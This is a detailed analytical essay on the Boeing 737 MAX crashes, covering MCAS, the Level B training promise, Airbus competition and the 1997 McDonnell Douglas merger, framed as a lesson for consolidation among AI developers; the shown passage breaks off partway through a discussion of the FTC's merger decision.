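# The Boeing 737 MAX: Was Competition with Airbus or the Loss of Competition to Blame, and What Follows for Merging AI Developers

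## The crashes, the aircraft and the two explanations

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a family that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. It entered airline service in May 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. In both accidents, a false sensor reading set off flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

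People disagree about why Boeing built and sold an aircraft with that flaw. One explanation is that competition with the European manufacturer Airbus rushed Boeing into a compromised design. Another is that Boeing had too little competition, having bought its last American rival in large airliners, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. The disagreement also matters outside aviation, because both supporters and opponents of concentrating advanced AI development in fewer organizations can cite the case.

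### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The sensor is a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. On the flight to Jakarta that night, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat, flipped two switches that cut electrical power to the tail trim and flew the rest of the way trimming by hand. The captain logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the uncommanded trim movement or the use of the switches, so the next crew had no record of either.

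Flight 610 left Jakarta the following morning. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that MCAS activated more than 20 times. For most of the flight, the captain cancelled each command with the electric trim switches on his control wheel. About a minute before the crash, he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

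On Ethiopian Airlines 302, bound from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, the left sensor failed shortly after take-off. Flight data in the Ethiopian investigators' final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), show that its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor read about 15. MCAS drove the nose down twice. The crew then cut power to the trim, so a third command had no effect. About two and a half minutes later the electric trim was working again, and a fourth command put the aircraft into a dive that the pilots could not stop, despite pulling on the controls with up to 110 pounds of force. The aircraft hit a field about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

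### How MCAS worked and failed

Boeing made the MAX by re-engining the 737, which means it fitted new engines to the existing design instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them slightly higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) reproduces an explanation of the consequence by Chris Brady, who runs a technical website on the 737. At high angles of attack, air flowing off the bigger engine housings produced extra lift. Because the housings sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, that lift tipped the nose up a little, and a pilot pulling back on the control column felt less resistance than before. US rules do not allow the controls to get lighter in this way as an aircraft nears a stall, the point at which the wing stops producing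 enough lift.

Boeing tried small changes to the wing, which were not enough, and then added MCAS. This software moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It operates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack is high. KNKT said Boeing added MCAS both to meet the rule about control forces and to make the MAX handle so much like the previous generation, the 737 Next Generation, that Next Generation pilots would need no simulator training. The second reason is commercial, and much of the argument about competition depends on it.

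Writers on the accidents disagree about whether MCAS was also meant to prevent stalls. Bergstra and Burgess, working from public information, thought it very plausible that it was not, and pointed out that the answer affects how the software should use its sensors. An anti-stall system should act if either of two sensors shows danger, because a missed warning could be fatal. If MCAS was meant only to keep control forces within the rules, a false alarm is the bigger risk, and the software should act only when both sensors agree. The MAX had two sensors, but MCAS used only one. Boeing later redesigned MCAS in line with the second approach, so that it compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

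A false reading did so much damage partly because MCAS had so much control over the stabiliser. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but during development it extended the software to lower speeds, where the limit became 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected with electric trim, the software reset and could push the nose down again about five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Pulling back on the column, which normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS.

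Boeing's safety analysis missed how these features would combine. Its engineers rated an unintended activation "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so they did not have to do the two kinds of formal analysis that trace how one failed part can make a whole system fail. KNKT concluded that one of these, a failure modes and effects analysis, could have exposed the weakness. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In the simulator, it tested an unintended movement of 0.6 degrees but never one of 2.5 degrees. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to trim out each push as it came.

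Pilots had little chance of knowingly meeting that expectation, because Boeing left MCAS out of their manuals and training. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. The House committee's staff found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not share that result with the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to.

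### Derivative aircraft and pilot training

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design to make a derivative aircraft can ask for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. It must show that the significant changes, and the areas they affect, meet newer standards, while unchanged parts can often remain under the older ones. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737 of 1967, and the FAA granted the amended certificate for the first MAX model on 8 March 2017. Boeing employees did part of the checking under delegated certification, in which the FAA authorises a manufacturer's staff to verify compliance on its behalf.

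Pilot training works similarly. Airline pilots hold a rating for a particular type of aircraft, and when they move to a close relative of it they take only differences training, which covers what has changed. For the MAX, Boeing aimed for Level B training, which pilots can do on a computer without a flight simulator. This is valuable to airlines because simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off the schedule. An airline with a common fleet can also assign any crew to any aircraft and keep one stock of parts. Lion Air, which had built its business around the 737, signed a $22 billion order for 230 of them in November 2011, including 201 MAXs.

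Commonality complicates the argument over competition. It helped Boeing compete with Airbus, which could not offer the same advantage to an airline already flying 737s. But it also protected Boeing from competition by making it expensive for those airlines to switch.

### What else the investigators found

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, in chronological order and without ranking them. Several concern the aircraft's design, but others concern the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. The engineer in Denpasar offered photographs as proof that he had tested the replacement sensor, but the investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. The first officer could not recall the emergency steps he was supposed to know by heart and was slow to find the checklist. His training records already noted problems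 with checklists and manual flying. Air traffic controllers added to the crew's workload by issuing eight heading instructions after the pilots had reported a flight control problem.

The Ethiopian case is more contested. The Ethiopian investigators named repeated MCAS commands, triggered by false sensor data, as the most probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, held that the sensor's vane had broken off after striking an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the final report left out its evidence. It also pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. It believed the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, as Aviation Week reported in *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX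 Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. But after the Lion Air crash, regulators had required only written instructions for pilots, not formal training.

The two accounts of Boeing's behaviour need to explain why the company produced an aircraft in which one sensor failure could start a fatal sequence of events, and why it told pilots so little about the software involved. Neither tries to explain the badly calibrated sensor in Florida or the bird strike over Addis Ababa, and neither needs to, because sensors will sometimes fail on any large fleet and crews will sometimes respond badly.

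### The rivalry reading and the lost-competition reading

The rivalry reading is that competition with Airbus caused the unsafe decisions. Airbus offered airlines the A320neo, a re-engined and more fuel-efficient version of its single-aisle jet. Boeing risked losing orders, so it responded with a re-engined 737 and committed itself to a tight schedule, low costs and minimal pilot training. Those commitments gave staff reasons to keep MCAS simple, play it down and avoid reopening the design. The House committee's majority staff listed production pressure first among five themes, linked it to "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, and identified several instances in which cost and schedule goals had endangered passengers. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors give the same explanation in their work on AI risk.

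The committee only partly supports this reading. Its other themes include concealment by Boeing and the company's influence over the FAA, and its staff wrote that the crashes had no single cause. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, described Boeing as "under pressure to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street" in the press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Even a company with no rivals can be under pressure to deliver profits.

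The lost-competition explanation is that Boeing grew careless because it faced too little competition. Buying McDonnell Douglas made it the only American manufacturer of large airliners. Its managers could then spend less on engineering and quality with little fear of losing business, and they could expect Washington to rescue a company the country could not do without. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, made this case in a speech in March 2024. Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC's Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It 'Too Big to Fail'* (2024) that she called Boeing the best example of how a "national champion" strategy can go wrong. A national champion is a firm that a government favours or shields because it represents the country in a strategic industry. Khan argued that Boeing had slowed its spending on innovation, let quality slip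 and come to treat skilled workers as a cost. Matt Stoller, a writer on monopoly, and the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, also hold this view.

The obvious objection to Khan's argument is that Boeing still competes with Airbus in large airliners, a market with two sellers. *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that Boeing declined while competition was getting tougher. This weakens the part of Khan's argument about customers more than the part about government, since a company can face a strong foreign rival and still count on protection at home. ITIF disputes the part about government too, on the ground that Boeing enjoys few of the benefits a true national champion receives.

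### The merger-culture explanation

A third account, the merger-culture explanation, starts from McDonnell Douglas, as Khan's does. It holds that managers and financial habits from McDonnell Douglas changed Boeing, whatever the state of competition. The journalist Peter Robison set it out in his book *Flying Blind*. The Daily Economy's *What's Wrong With Boeing?* summarizes him as arguing that the acquired company's culture came to dominate its buyer, and that leaders put the share price and executive bonuses ahead of engineering. ITIF rejected Khan's argument outright but allowed that this one may have merit. Those positions are consistent because, if Robison is right, the merger did its harm through the people it put in charge, and it could have done the same in an industry with five manufacturers.

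Critics of Boeing often don't separate the two explanations. In an essay from his newsletter on monopoly, excerpted by Hasnain in *The Coming Boeing Bailout?*, Stoller blames a 1990s merger for ruining the company, and dwells on the 2005 hiring of a chief executive without a background in aviation engineering. In a Guardian article that The Mound of Sound quotes in *The Decay of Capitalism* (2019), he cites $43 billion in share buybacks over roughly the years in which Boeing shed a fifth of its workforce. These facts fit an explanation based on the merger's effect on Boeing's culture at least as well as one based on a shortage of competitors.

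### What each account has to show

To blame the rivalry with Airbus, one has to show that the race for orders led Boeing to rely on a single sensor, accept the "major" rating and leave MCAS out of the manuals, and that Boeing would probably have decided better without such a rival. Showing that Airbus prompted Boeing to build the MAX is not enough, because re-engined aircraft can be safe. The case is harder to make because KNKT found that the assumptions about how pilots would react, though wrong, were consistent with industry-wide guidelines, so an unhurried programme might have made some of the same errors. The test pilot's 10-second reaction is harder to attribute to common practice. So is Boeing's failure to change the design adequately after an employee working on the FAA's behalf warned the company in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor data.

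The lost-competition explanation depends on evidence that useful competition disappeared because of the merger or in the years after it, and that Boeing's managers then acted as if their customers and the government would stay with them regardless. Evidence that airlines had no alternative supplier, or that the FAA deferred to Boeing because of its position, supports this explanation, while evidence that managers feared losing orders to Airbus counts against it.

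The merger-culture explanation requires evidence from inside Boeing that practices changed after 1997, that they changed because of what McDonnell Douglas brought to the company, and that the changes reached the engineers working on the MAX. Even if this were shown, it would provide little guidance on how many competitors an industry should have.

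## How competition with the A320neo shaped the 737 MAX

### From a new aircraft to new engines

Airbus launched the A320neo ("new engine option") in December 2010 and promised that its new engines would make the aircraft up to 15 percent more fuel-efficient. *Boeing 737 MAX*, by Larcker and Tayan of Stanford's business school, puts fuel at 15 to 20 percent of an airline's spending, so a 15 percent improvement would cut total costs by 2 or 3 percent. That is a large saving for an airline, because passengers will switch carriers over a small difference in fare.

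Boeing's managers at first played down the threat from the A320neo. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran the commercial aircraft division, told employees he did not think Boeing would re-engine the 737, because it was hard to make a business case for it. He said every customer he talked to had trouble seeing why a re-engined aircraft made sense. He expected Boeing to build a new small aircraft instead, which might appear towards the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering an all-new replacement for the 737 since 2005, under the name Project Yellowstone.

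That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called his counterpart at Boeing, Jim McNerney. According to a New York Times account cited by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Arpey said that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus and that Boeing would have to offer something comparable soon to keep the airline's business. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade.

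On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft of the A320 family, 130 of them A320neos. It also committed to 100 current-model 737s and 100 re-engined ones, which Boeing had not yet confirmed it would build. Boeing launched the MAX on 30 August with commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft. In the press release Albaugh promised that the re-engined 737 would have the lowest operating costs in its market.

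This reversal is hard to explain without competition from Airbus. Albaugh may have overstated his doubts in January, since executives have reason to disparage a competitor's new product and he added that Boeing had made no firm decision. The trade publication Leeham News later reported that Boeing had a re-engined design in reserve. But the company was planning a new aircraft until one of its most loyal customers threatened to leave. Its managers clearly feared losing orders, which is evidence against blaming this decision on a loss of competition.

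### Why waiting was expensive

In 2011 the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. Albaugh presumably knew in January that a new aircraft would cost far more, so the $7 billion difference alone cannot explain the change of plan. He and his colleagues learned from American's threat how much they could lose by waiting.

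Larcker and Tayan estimate that a manufacturer needs five to nine years to design, build and certify a new aircraft, and three to five years to modify an existing one. An all-new aircraft would therefore have arrived two to four years later than a re-engined 737. Without a rival, Boeing could have made airlines that wanted lower fuel bills wait, and would have made most of those sales eventually. But those airlines could buy the A320neo from Airbus instead, and the cost of switching fleets would have kept many from coming back soon. Airbus announced more than 1,200 A320neo orders in 2011 alone.

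Moody's, the credit-rating agency, later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, and at its peak the company built 52 a month. At those rates, the extra $7 billion for a new aircraft is roughly the profit from nine to eleven months of production. Losing two years of sales would have cost more than twice as much. This comparison overstates the danger of delay, because it uses peak output and ignores the older 737s that Boeing would have kept selling in the meantime. Still, a manager who expected to lose even half of those sales had good reason to prefer the quicker option.

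The 787 Dreamliner, Boeing's other main programme, added to the financial pressure from Airbus. It was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each aircraft, and by January 2015 its production losses exceeded $26 billion. The House committee's staff wrote that Boeing needed a profitable aircraft and believed the MAX would be one. Boeing would have needed the money whatever Airbus did, though without rivals it could have raised its prices to get it.

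In re-engining the 737 to match the A320neo quickly, Boeing also took on a harder job than Airbus had. The A320 stood high enough off the ground to take larger engines without much redesign, but the older 737 did not. Longer landing gear would have made room, but Boeing would have had to redesign the wings, which hold the gear, and the fuselage, into which it folds, and pilots would have needed more training. Boeing instead moved the engines forward, then added MCAS to correct the way the aircraft handled.

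Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing re-engined the 737, why it hurried, and why it needed something like MCAS, but it does not yet explain why MCAS was dangerous. A 737 MAX whose software compared both angle-of-attack sensors, as the redesigned version does, would have competed with the A320neo just as well.

### A promise made before the design

Boeing sold the MAX on the promise that pilots of the previous generation could move to it without simulator training. In December 2011, four months after the launch, it agreed to financial penalties for breaking that promise in a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer. The House committee's staff describe the terms in two ways, both based on a letter from Southwest. In their summary, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. In their chapter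 on training, Boeing would have owed the $1 million if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two generations interchangeably for any reason. Boeing would also have reimbursed training costs beyond ten hours.

Southwest had 200 MAXs on firm order in January 2017 and options on another 191, so the staff estimated that a rebate of $1 million per aircraft could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing could have afforded this, since by Moody's estimate the rebate would have taken 7 or 8 percent of the profit on each aircraft.

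Delay would probably have cost more, because simulators were scarce. Even in January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. A simulator requirement could therefore have kept new aircraft on the ground for months while crews waited for training. Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot whose job included settling training requirements with the FAA, warned the heads of the programme about this in February 2015, writing that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for early customers.

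Boeing made the promise before it settled the design in 2013, and well before the FAA ruled on training in August 2016. From then on, engineers had to fit the aircraft to it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B training was a "design objective", and Forkner listed it in 2013 among the programme's "ground rules". In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course, without mentioning that the FAA had yet to decide. A few months earlier, it had shown Ethiopian Airlines a slide promising Level B training only, with a small note that this was pending certification.

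Some FAA officials disagreed with Boeing. In May 2015 the manager of the Seattle group that would set the training requirements listed six new systems, not including MCAS, that might call for more than computer-based training. He thought three of them would probably require a simulator. He also complained that Boeing had been arguing for three years that it could not meet the newest certification rules because of their effect on crew training. The group later accepted Boeing's answers on all six systems and approved Level B training. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours, although Boeing had allowed for up to 16.

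Ordinary commercial practice can explain why Boeing wanted Level B training. The FAA manager wrote that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. Even a monopolist would have a reason to do so, since an airline that already owns older 737s can keep flying them if the new model is too expensive to adopt. But a monopolist would hardly have agreed to a penalty of $1 million per aircraft, as Boeing did with Southwest in the same year that American had shown how easily a loyal customer could turn to Airbus. Competition therefore helps to explain why Boeing committed to Level B training before it knew what it was building.

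### How the promise shaped MCAS

In May 2013 Teal sent senior engineers a list of programme risks. One was that the changes on the MAX might push pilot training above Level B, and he named a change "driven by the addition of MCAS" as a concern. About two weeks later, several employees began discussing how to describe MCAS. The summary of their meeting contains the most direct evidence connecting the sales promise to the secrecy about MCAS. Its writer warned that stressing that MCAS was new could mean a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function that also moved the stabiliser automatically. A Boeing employee who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

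Teal later told the committee's staff that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B training, but his email contradicts this. He also said he had not known about the meeting. That may well be true, and if so, employees below him were protecting the training goal without needing to be told.

The same goal affected other equipment. In 2013 and 2014 some engineers wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a back-up system that Boeing already fitted to the 787. An aircraft normally calculates its airspeed from air pressure measured by small tubes on the nose. If those fail, a synthetic system can estimate the speed from other data, including satellite positioning, the last known wind and the angle of attack. Because it uses the angle of attack, it can also help reveal a bad angle-of-attack sensor. In February 2013 a technical pilot replied that making the system standard "would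 likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

A year later, Boeing engineers recommended the system for both the MAX and the previous generation in an internal paper on loss-of-control accidents. Managers did not adopt it. A Boeing engineer said in a complaint, reported by the Seattle Times and the New York Times, that employees raised the idea three times and that managers turned it down because of cost and the possible effect on training. The engineer later told a Senate committee that his manager had said in 2015 that "people have to die before Boeing will change things."

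This case is better evidence of a trade-off between training and safety than most of what is known about MCAS, because people proposed a specific safety feature and a colleague gave the training goal as a reason against it. Its connection to the crashes is weaker. The committee's staff thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian crew worked out what was wrong without it and still crashed.

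### The ten-second test and the 2016 expansion

In November 2012, more than four years before certification, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator test. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about it but did not report it to the agency.

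The single slow response gave Boeing a reason to test more pilots, although it does not prove that most would fail. The company instead relied on the assumption that crews would react quickly. The training promise made that assumption convenient, because if Boeing had concluded that ordinary pilots needed practice to recognise an MCAS failure, it would have had to tell the FAA that they needed a simulator. This motive is an inference, since no document described by the committee's staff shows anyone at Boeing reasoning this way. The June 2013 meeting does show that employees thought about MCAS in terms of training requirements.

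Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016 for a technical reason. After test flights began that January, Boeing found that MCAS had to act more strongly at low speed to meet certification requirements on how the aircraft behaved near a stall. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved the change in March. Within hours Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the expansion until after the Lion Air crash.

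The committee's staff wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions, though the timing looks incriminating. They found stronger evidence of negligence. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Teal told the staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

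A tight schedule may explain why nobody repeated the analysis, since the change came late and Boeing aimed to certify the aircraft within a year. It does less to explain Teal's ignorance. He was responsible for approving the main design decisions but supervised no engineers. He said that in one sense none of them worked for him, but in another "all of them worked for me". A company can divide responsibility this way whether or not it has a competitor.

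### What the chief technical pilot wrote

The emails and messages of Forkner, who became chief technical pilot for the 737 in 2015, are among the best-known evidence in the case. They show how an employee several levels below the chief executive understood what the company wanted.

In July 2014, while discussing a checklist with a colleague, Forkner wanted to treat one trim technique as a basic skill that pilots would find intuitive, because that posed the least risk to Level B. The colleague feared that younger pilots, and those who relied too much on automation, no longer found it intuitive. Forkner agreed that pilots might lack the skill but kept to the training goal: "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training ..." That December he predicted that he would be blamed if Boeing lost Level B. In November 2015 he described failure to get Level B training for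 a system that warns of excessive banking as a "planet-killer for the MAX".

After the FAA approved Level B training, Forkner tried to dissuade airlines from requiring more than that minimum. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training. In June he complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need it, perhaps "because of their own stupidity". He told a customer that month that there was "absolutely no reason" to require simulator sessions, and the House committee's staff found that he talked at least one airline out of them. By December he boasted that such calls saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

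These exchanges support the rivalry explanation less clearly than the 2013 meeting does. A company competing for customers usually tries to give them what they ask for, and some of these customers were asking for more training. Boeing probably worried that if one airline required it, regulators and other airlines would follow. But Boeing could resist these requests partly because the customers had already ordered the aircraft, and an airline as committed to the 737 as Lion Air could not easily leave. Boeing made the promise because it feared losing customers, but was then able to hold them to it partly because of the cost of switching.

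Forkner's superiors, Leverkuhn and Teal, said they had not known he was pressing airlines to avoid simulators, and he reported through a different part of the company. Boeing apologised for the language in the messages in January 2020 and said it was inconsistent with the company's values. But in September 2016 Boeing had given Forkner's team an award for its part in developing the Level B training.

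### Schedule pressure in development

Leverkuhn had countdown clocks installed in the conference room where senior managers held business reviews and technical review boards. One counted down to the day workers would first power on the aircraft, and another to its first flight. He told the committee's staff that the clocks were meant to generate excitement and that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". Teal said the clocks helped keep everyone on schedule. He received restricted stock options when the MAX made its first flight in January 2016.

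Larcker and Tayan cite accounts from engineers on the programme of producing technical drawings at roughly twice the normal pace and constantly hearing about the cost of a day's delay. One engineer said that certification staff in particular felt pressure to treat changes to the MAX as minor. This complaint is the most relevant to MCAS, because Boeing avoided closer scrutiny of the software by presenting it as a small addition to an old system.

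Some widely quoted remarks are weaker evidence than they seem. One employee asked a colleague whether he would put his family on "a MAX simulator trained aircraft". According to the House committee's staff, he wrote this in February 2018, almost a year after certification, while complaining about 180 reported faults in a MAX training simulator at London Gatwick. Larcker and Tayan treat the remark as a sign that engineers doubted the safety of their own design, but the employee and his colleagues were worried about rushed work on the simulators.

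### Production pressure at Renton

After certification, the pressure continued at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, which built 42 aircraft a month in 2014 and 52 at its peak. Some suppliers could not keep up, and in June 2018 more than three dozen unfinished 737s stood outside the factory waiting for parts. Employees had to do some tasks out of the usual order, which made mistakes more likely.

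That month Ed Pierson, a manager at the plant and a former naval squadron commander, emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, about exhausted workers and falling quality. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would halt production in those conditions. According to Pierson, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept raising output, and Pierson retired early. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had told analysts in January that the increase was on track, with no unusual problems.

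Pierson's warning shows much about how Boeing treated safety concerns, but it is doubtful that it bears on the crashes. MCAS would have responded to a false reading the same way on a perfectly built aircraft. The faulty Lion Air sensor came from a repair shop in Florida, and the NTSB attributed the Ethiopian sensor's failure to a bird strike.

The pressure on the Renton factory also differed somewhat from the pressure on the designers. In 2011 Boeing's managers feared having too few orders. By 2018 they had a backlog of more than 4,000 aircraft and could not build them fast enough. Moody's estimated that each month at the peak production rate brought in between $624 million and $780 million. Late deliveries might have annoyed airlines and helped Airbus, but a monopolist with a full order book would also have wanted to collect that money quickly.

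### Boeing's defence

Leverkuhn and Teal argued that the training goal was about safety. Leverkuhn said a pilot might fly an older 737 from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX from Kansas City to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which one he was in. Teal called the cost of extra training minor and said that if a regulator had required the training, it would have meant Boeing had failed to make the two aircraft similar enough to be safe. Both men said they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract, and that nobody had specifically briefed Boeing's top executives on the training issue. Teal also said he had never really worried about getting Level B.

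There is a reasonable argument for making the MAX handle like its predecessor, since pilots who move between the two aircraft in one day are less likely to make mistakes if both respond in the same way. But that does not justify hiding MCAS, the software that made the MAX handle that way. Pilots could have flown an aircraft that felt familiar and still known that MCAS existed and how to recognise a failure. Forkner described the benefit of avoiding simulator training in dollars.

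Boeing also maintained that it had followed the rules. After the second crash, Muilenburg said the company had designed and certified MCAS according to its standards, and he had seen no "technical slip or gap". In a draft review in February 2019, FAA staff also found no breach of the regulations, though they questioned some of the assumptions about how pilots would respond. If they were right, the rules allowed a dangerous design, and Boeing's competitors could have produced one too. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, giving up the promise on which it had sold the plane.

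Most of this evidence became public through the House committee's report. Democratic staff wrote it, chose which emails to quote, and presented Boeing's side mainly through interview extracts and company statements. They had a large record, including about 600,000 pages of documents and two dozen interviews. The contract terms, dates and emails are therefore more reliable than the staff's judgements about motive. For some important episodes, including Arpey's telephone call, the staff relied on newspaper reports.

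### The single sensor

There is little evidence that competition led Boeing to make MCAS rely on a single sensor. The aircraft already had two, so using only one did not save Boeing the price of a sensor. In December 2015 an employee working on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness. The House committee's staff attribute the lack of redundancy to faulty assumptions, above all that pilots would quickly deal with any malfunction.

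The training goal could still have played a part. If software compares two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, pilots may need to know that it exists. An engineer who wanted to avoid drawing attention to MCAS would therefore have had a reason to rely on one sensor. This is a plausible guess about motives, but the simpler explanation is that Boeing's engineers thought the failure was unlikely to be serious. If the chief project engineer did not know that the software used one sensor, he cannot have accepted the risk in order to beat Airbus.

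*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests how competition could contribute to a choice that nobody made for competitive reasons. It traces the design of the MAX to "competitive pressure" and argues that Boeing then drifted into danger through a series of compromises, each of which somebody had judged acceptable. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way an organisation comes to regard a risky practice as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

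The idea fits the gradual expansion of MCAS fairly well, but it gives only limited support to the view that rivalry with Airbus was to blame. Of the four causes of drift that Barkett and colleagues list, only pressure to produce is closely related to competition. The others are false confidence from past success, information that fails to reach the people who need it, and weak outside oversight. Their first example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it under schedule pressure, but did not risk losing an airline's order to a rival, as Boeing did.

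### The alert that did not work

Boeing withheld information about more than MCAS. Because of a software error, the alert that warns pilots when sensors disagree worked only on the fewer than 20 percent of aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. Its employees decided to put off the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a longer version of the aircraft. They drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it.

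By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. It had also given Lion Air a manual dated August 2018 that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing and the FAA both held that the alert was not critical to safety, but KNKT concluded that its absence had deprived the crew of useful information.

Competition explains the secrecy about MCAS much better than it explains Boeing's failure to tell airlines about the faulty alert. Boeing's employees had a clear commercial motive for describing MCAS as an old function, and they put that motive in writing. By August 2017, the FAA had already certified the MAX and approved its training, and a notice about a faulty alert probably would not have sent customers to Airbus. When a member of Congress asked why Boeing had not told airlines, John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's commercial division, said he was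 not sure. Carelessness, or a habit of telling customers as little as possible, seems a more likely cause.

### Between the two crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing warned MAX pilots that a false sensor reading could cause the plane to push its nose down. The warning did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked about it. In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid. It proposed Level A training, the lowest level, under which pilots would only have to read about the software. The FAA answered on 1 March that this might not be enough, and flight 302 crashed nine days later.

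The FAA had estimated in December that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. Boeing was already working on new software, so the risk over a few months was much smaller. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing finished the software, and said it did not have the data to justify grounding them.

The training promise was clearly still influencing Boeing in January 2019, since the company was asking for even less training than before. Competition with Airbus is a much less convincing explanation for why the MAX stayed in the air. A grounding would have cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars a month in delayed deliveries even if Airbus had not existed, so a monopolist would have resisted it too. The FAA had no sales at stake, yet it also chose to wait. Competition with Airbus can explain the FAA's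 decision only if the agency had come to treat Boeing's commercial interests as its own.

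## How much competition the 1997 merger removed

American Airlines could threaten to leave Boeing in 2011 because Airbus had aircraft to sell it. Before 1997 it could also have gone to McDonnell Douglas. The argument that Boeing had too little competition depends partly on how much that third choice mattered, which two regulators examined after Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas in December 1996. The FTC cleared the deal on 1 July 1997, and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, cleared it with conditions on 30 July.

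### What the FTC decided

Four of the five FTC commissioners voted to allow the merger, though they admitted that it looked bad at first sight. Boeing already made about 60 percent of large commercial aircraft sales, and it was buying a direct competitor that was not failing. Airbus would be the only competitor left, and a new company would find it extremely hard to enter the market.

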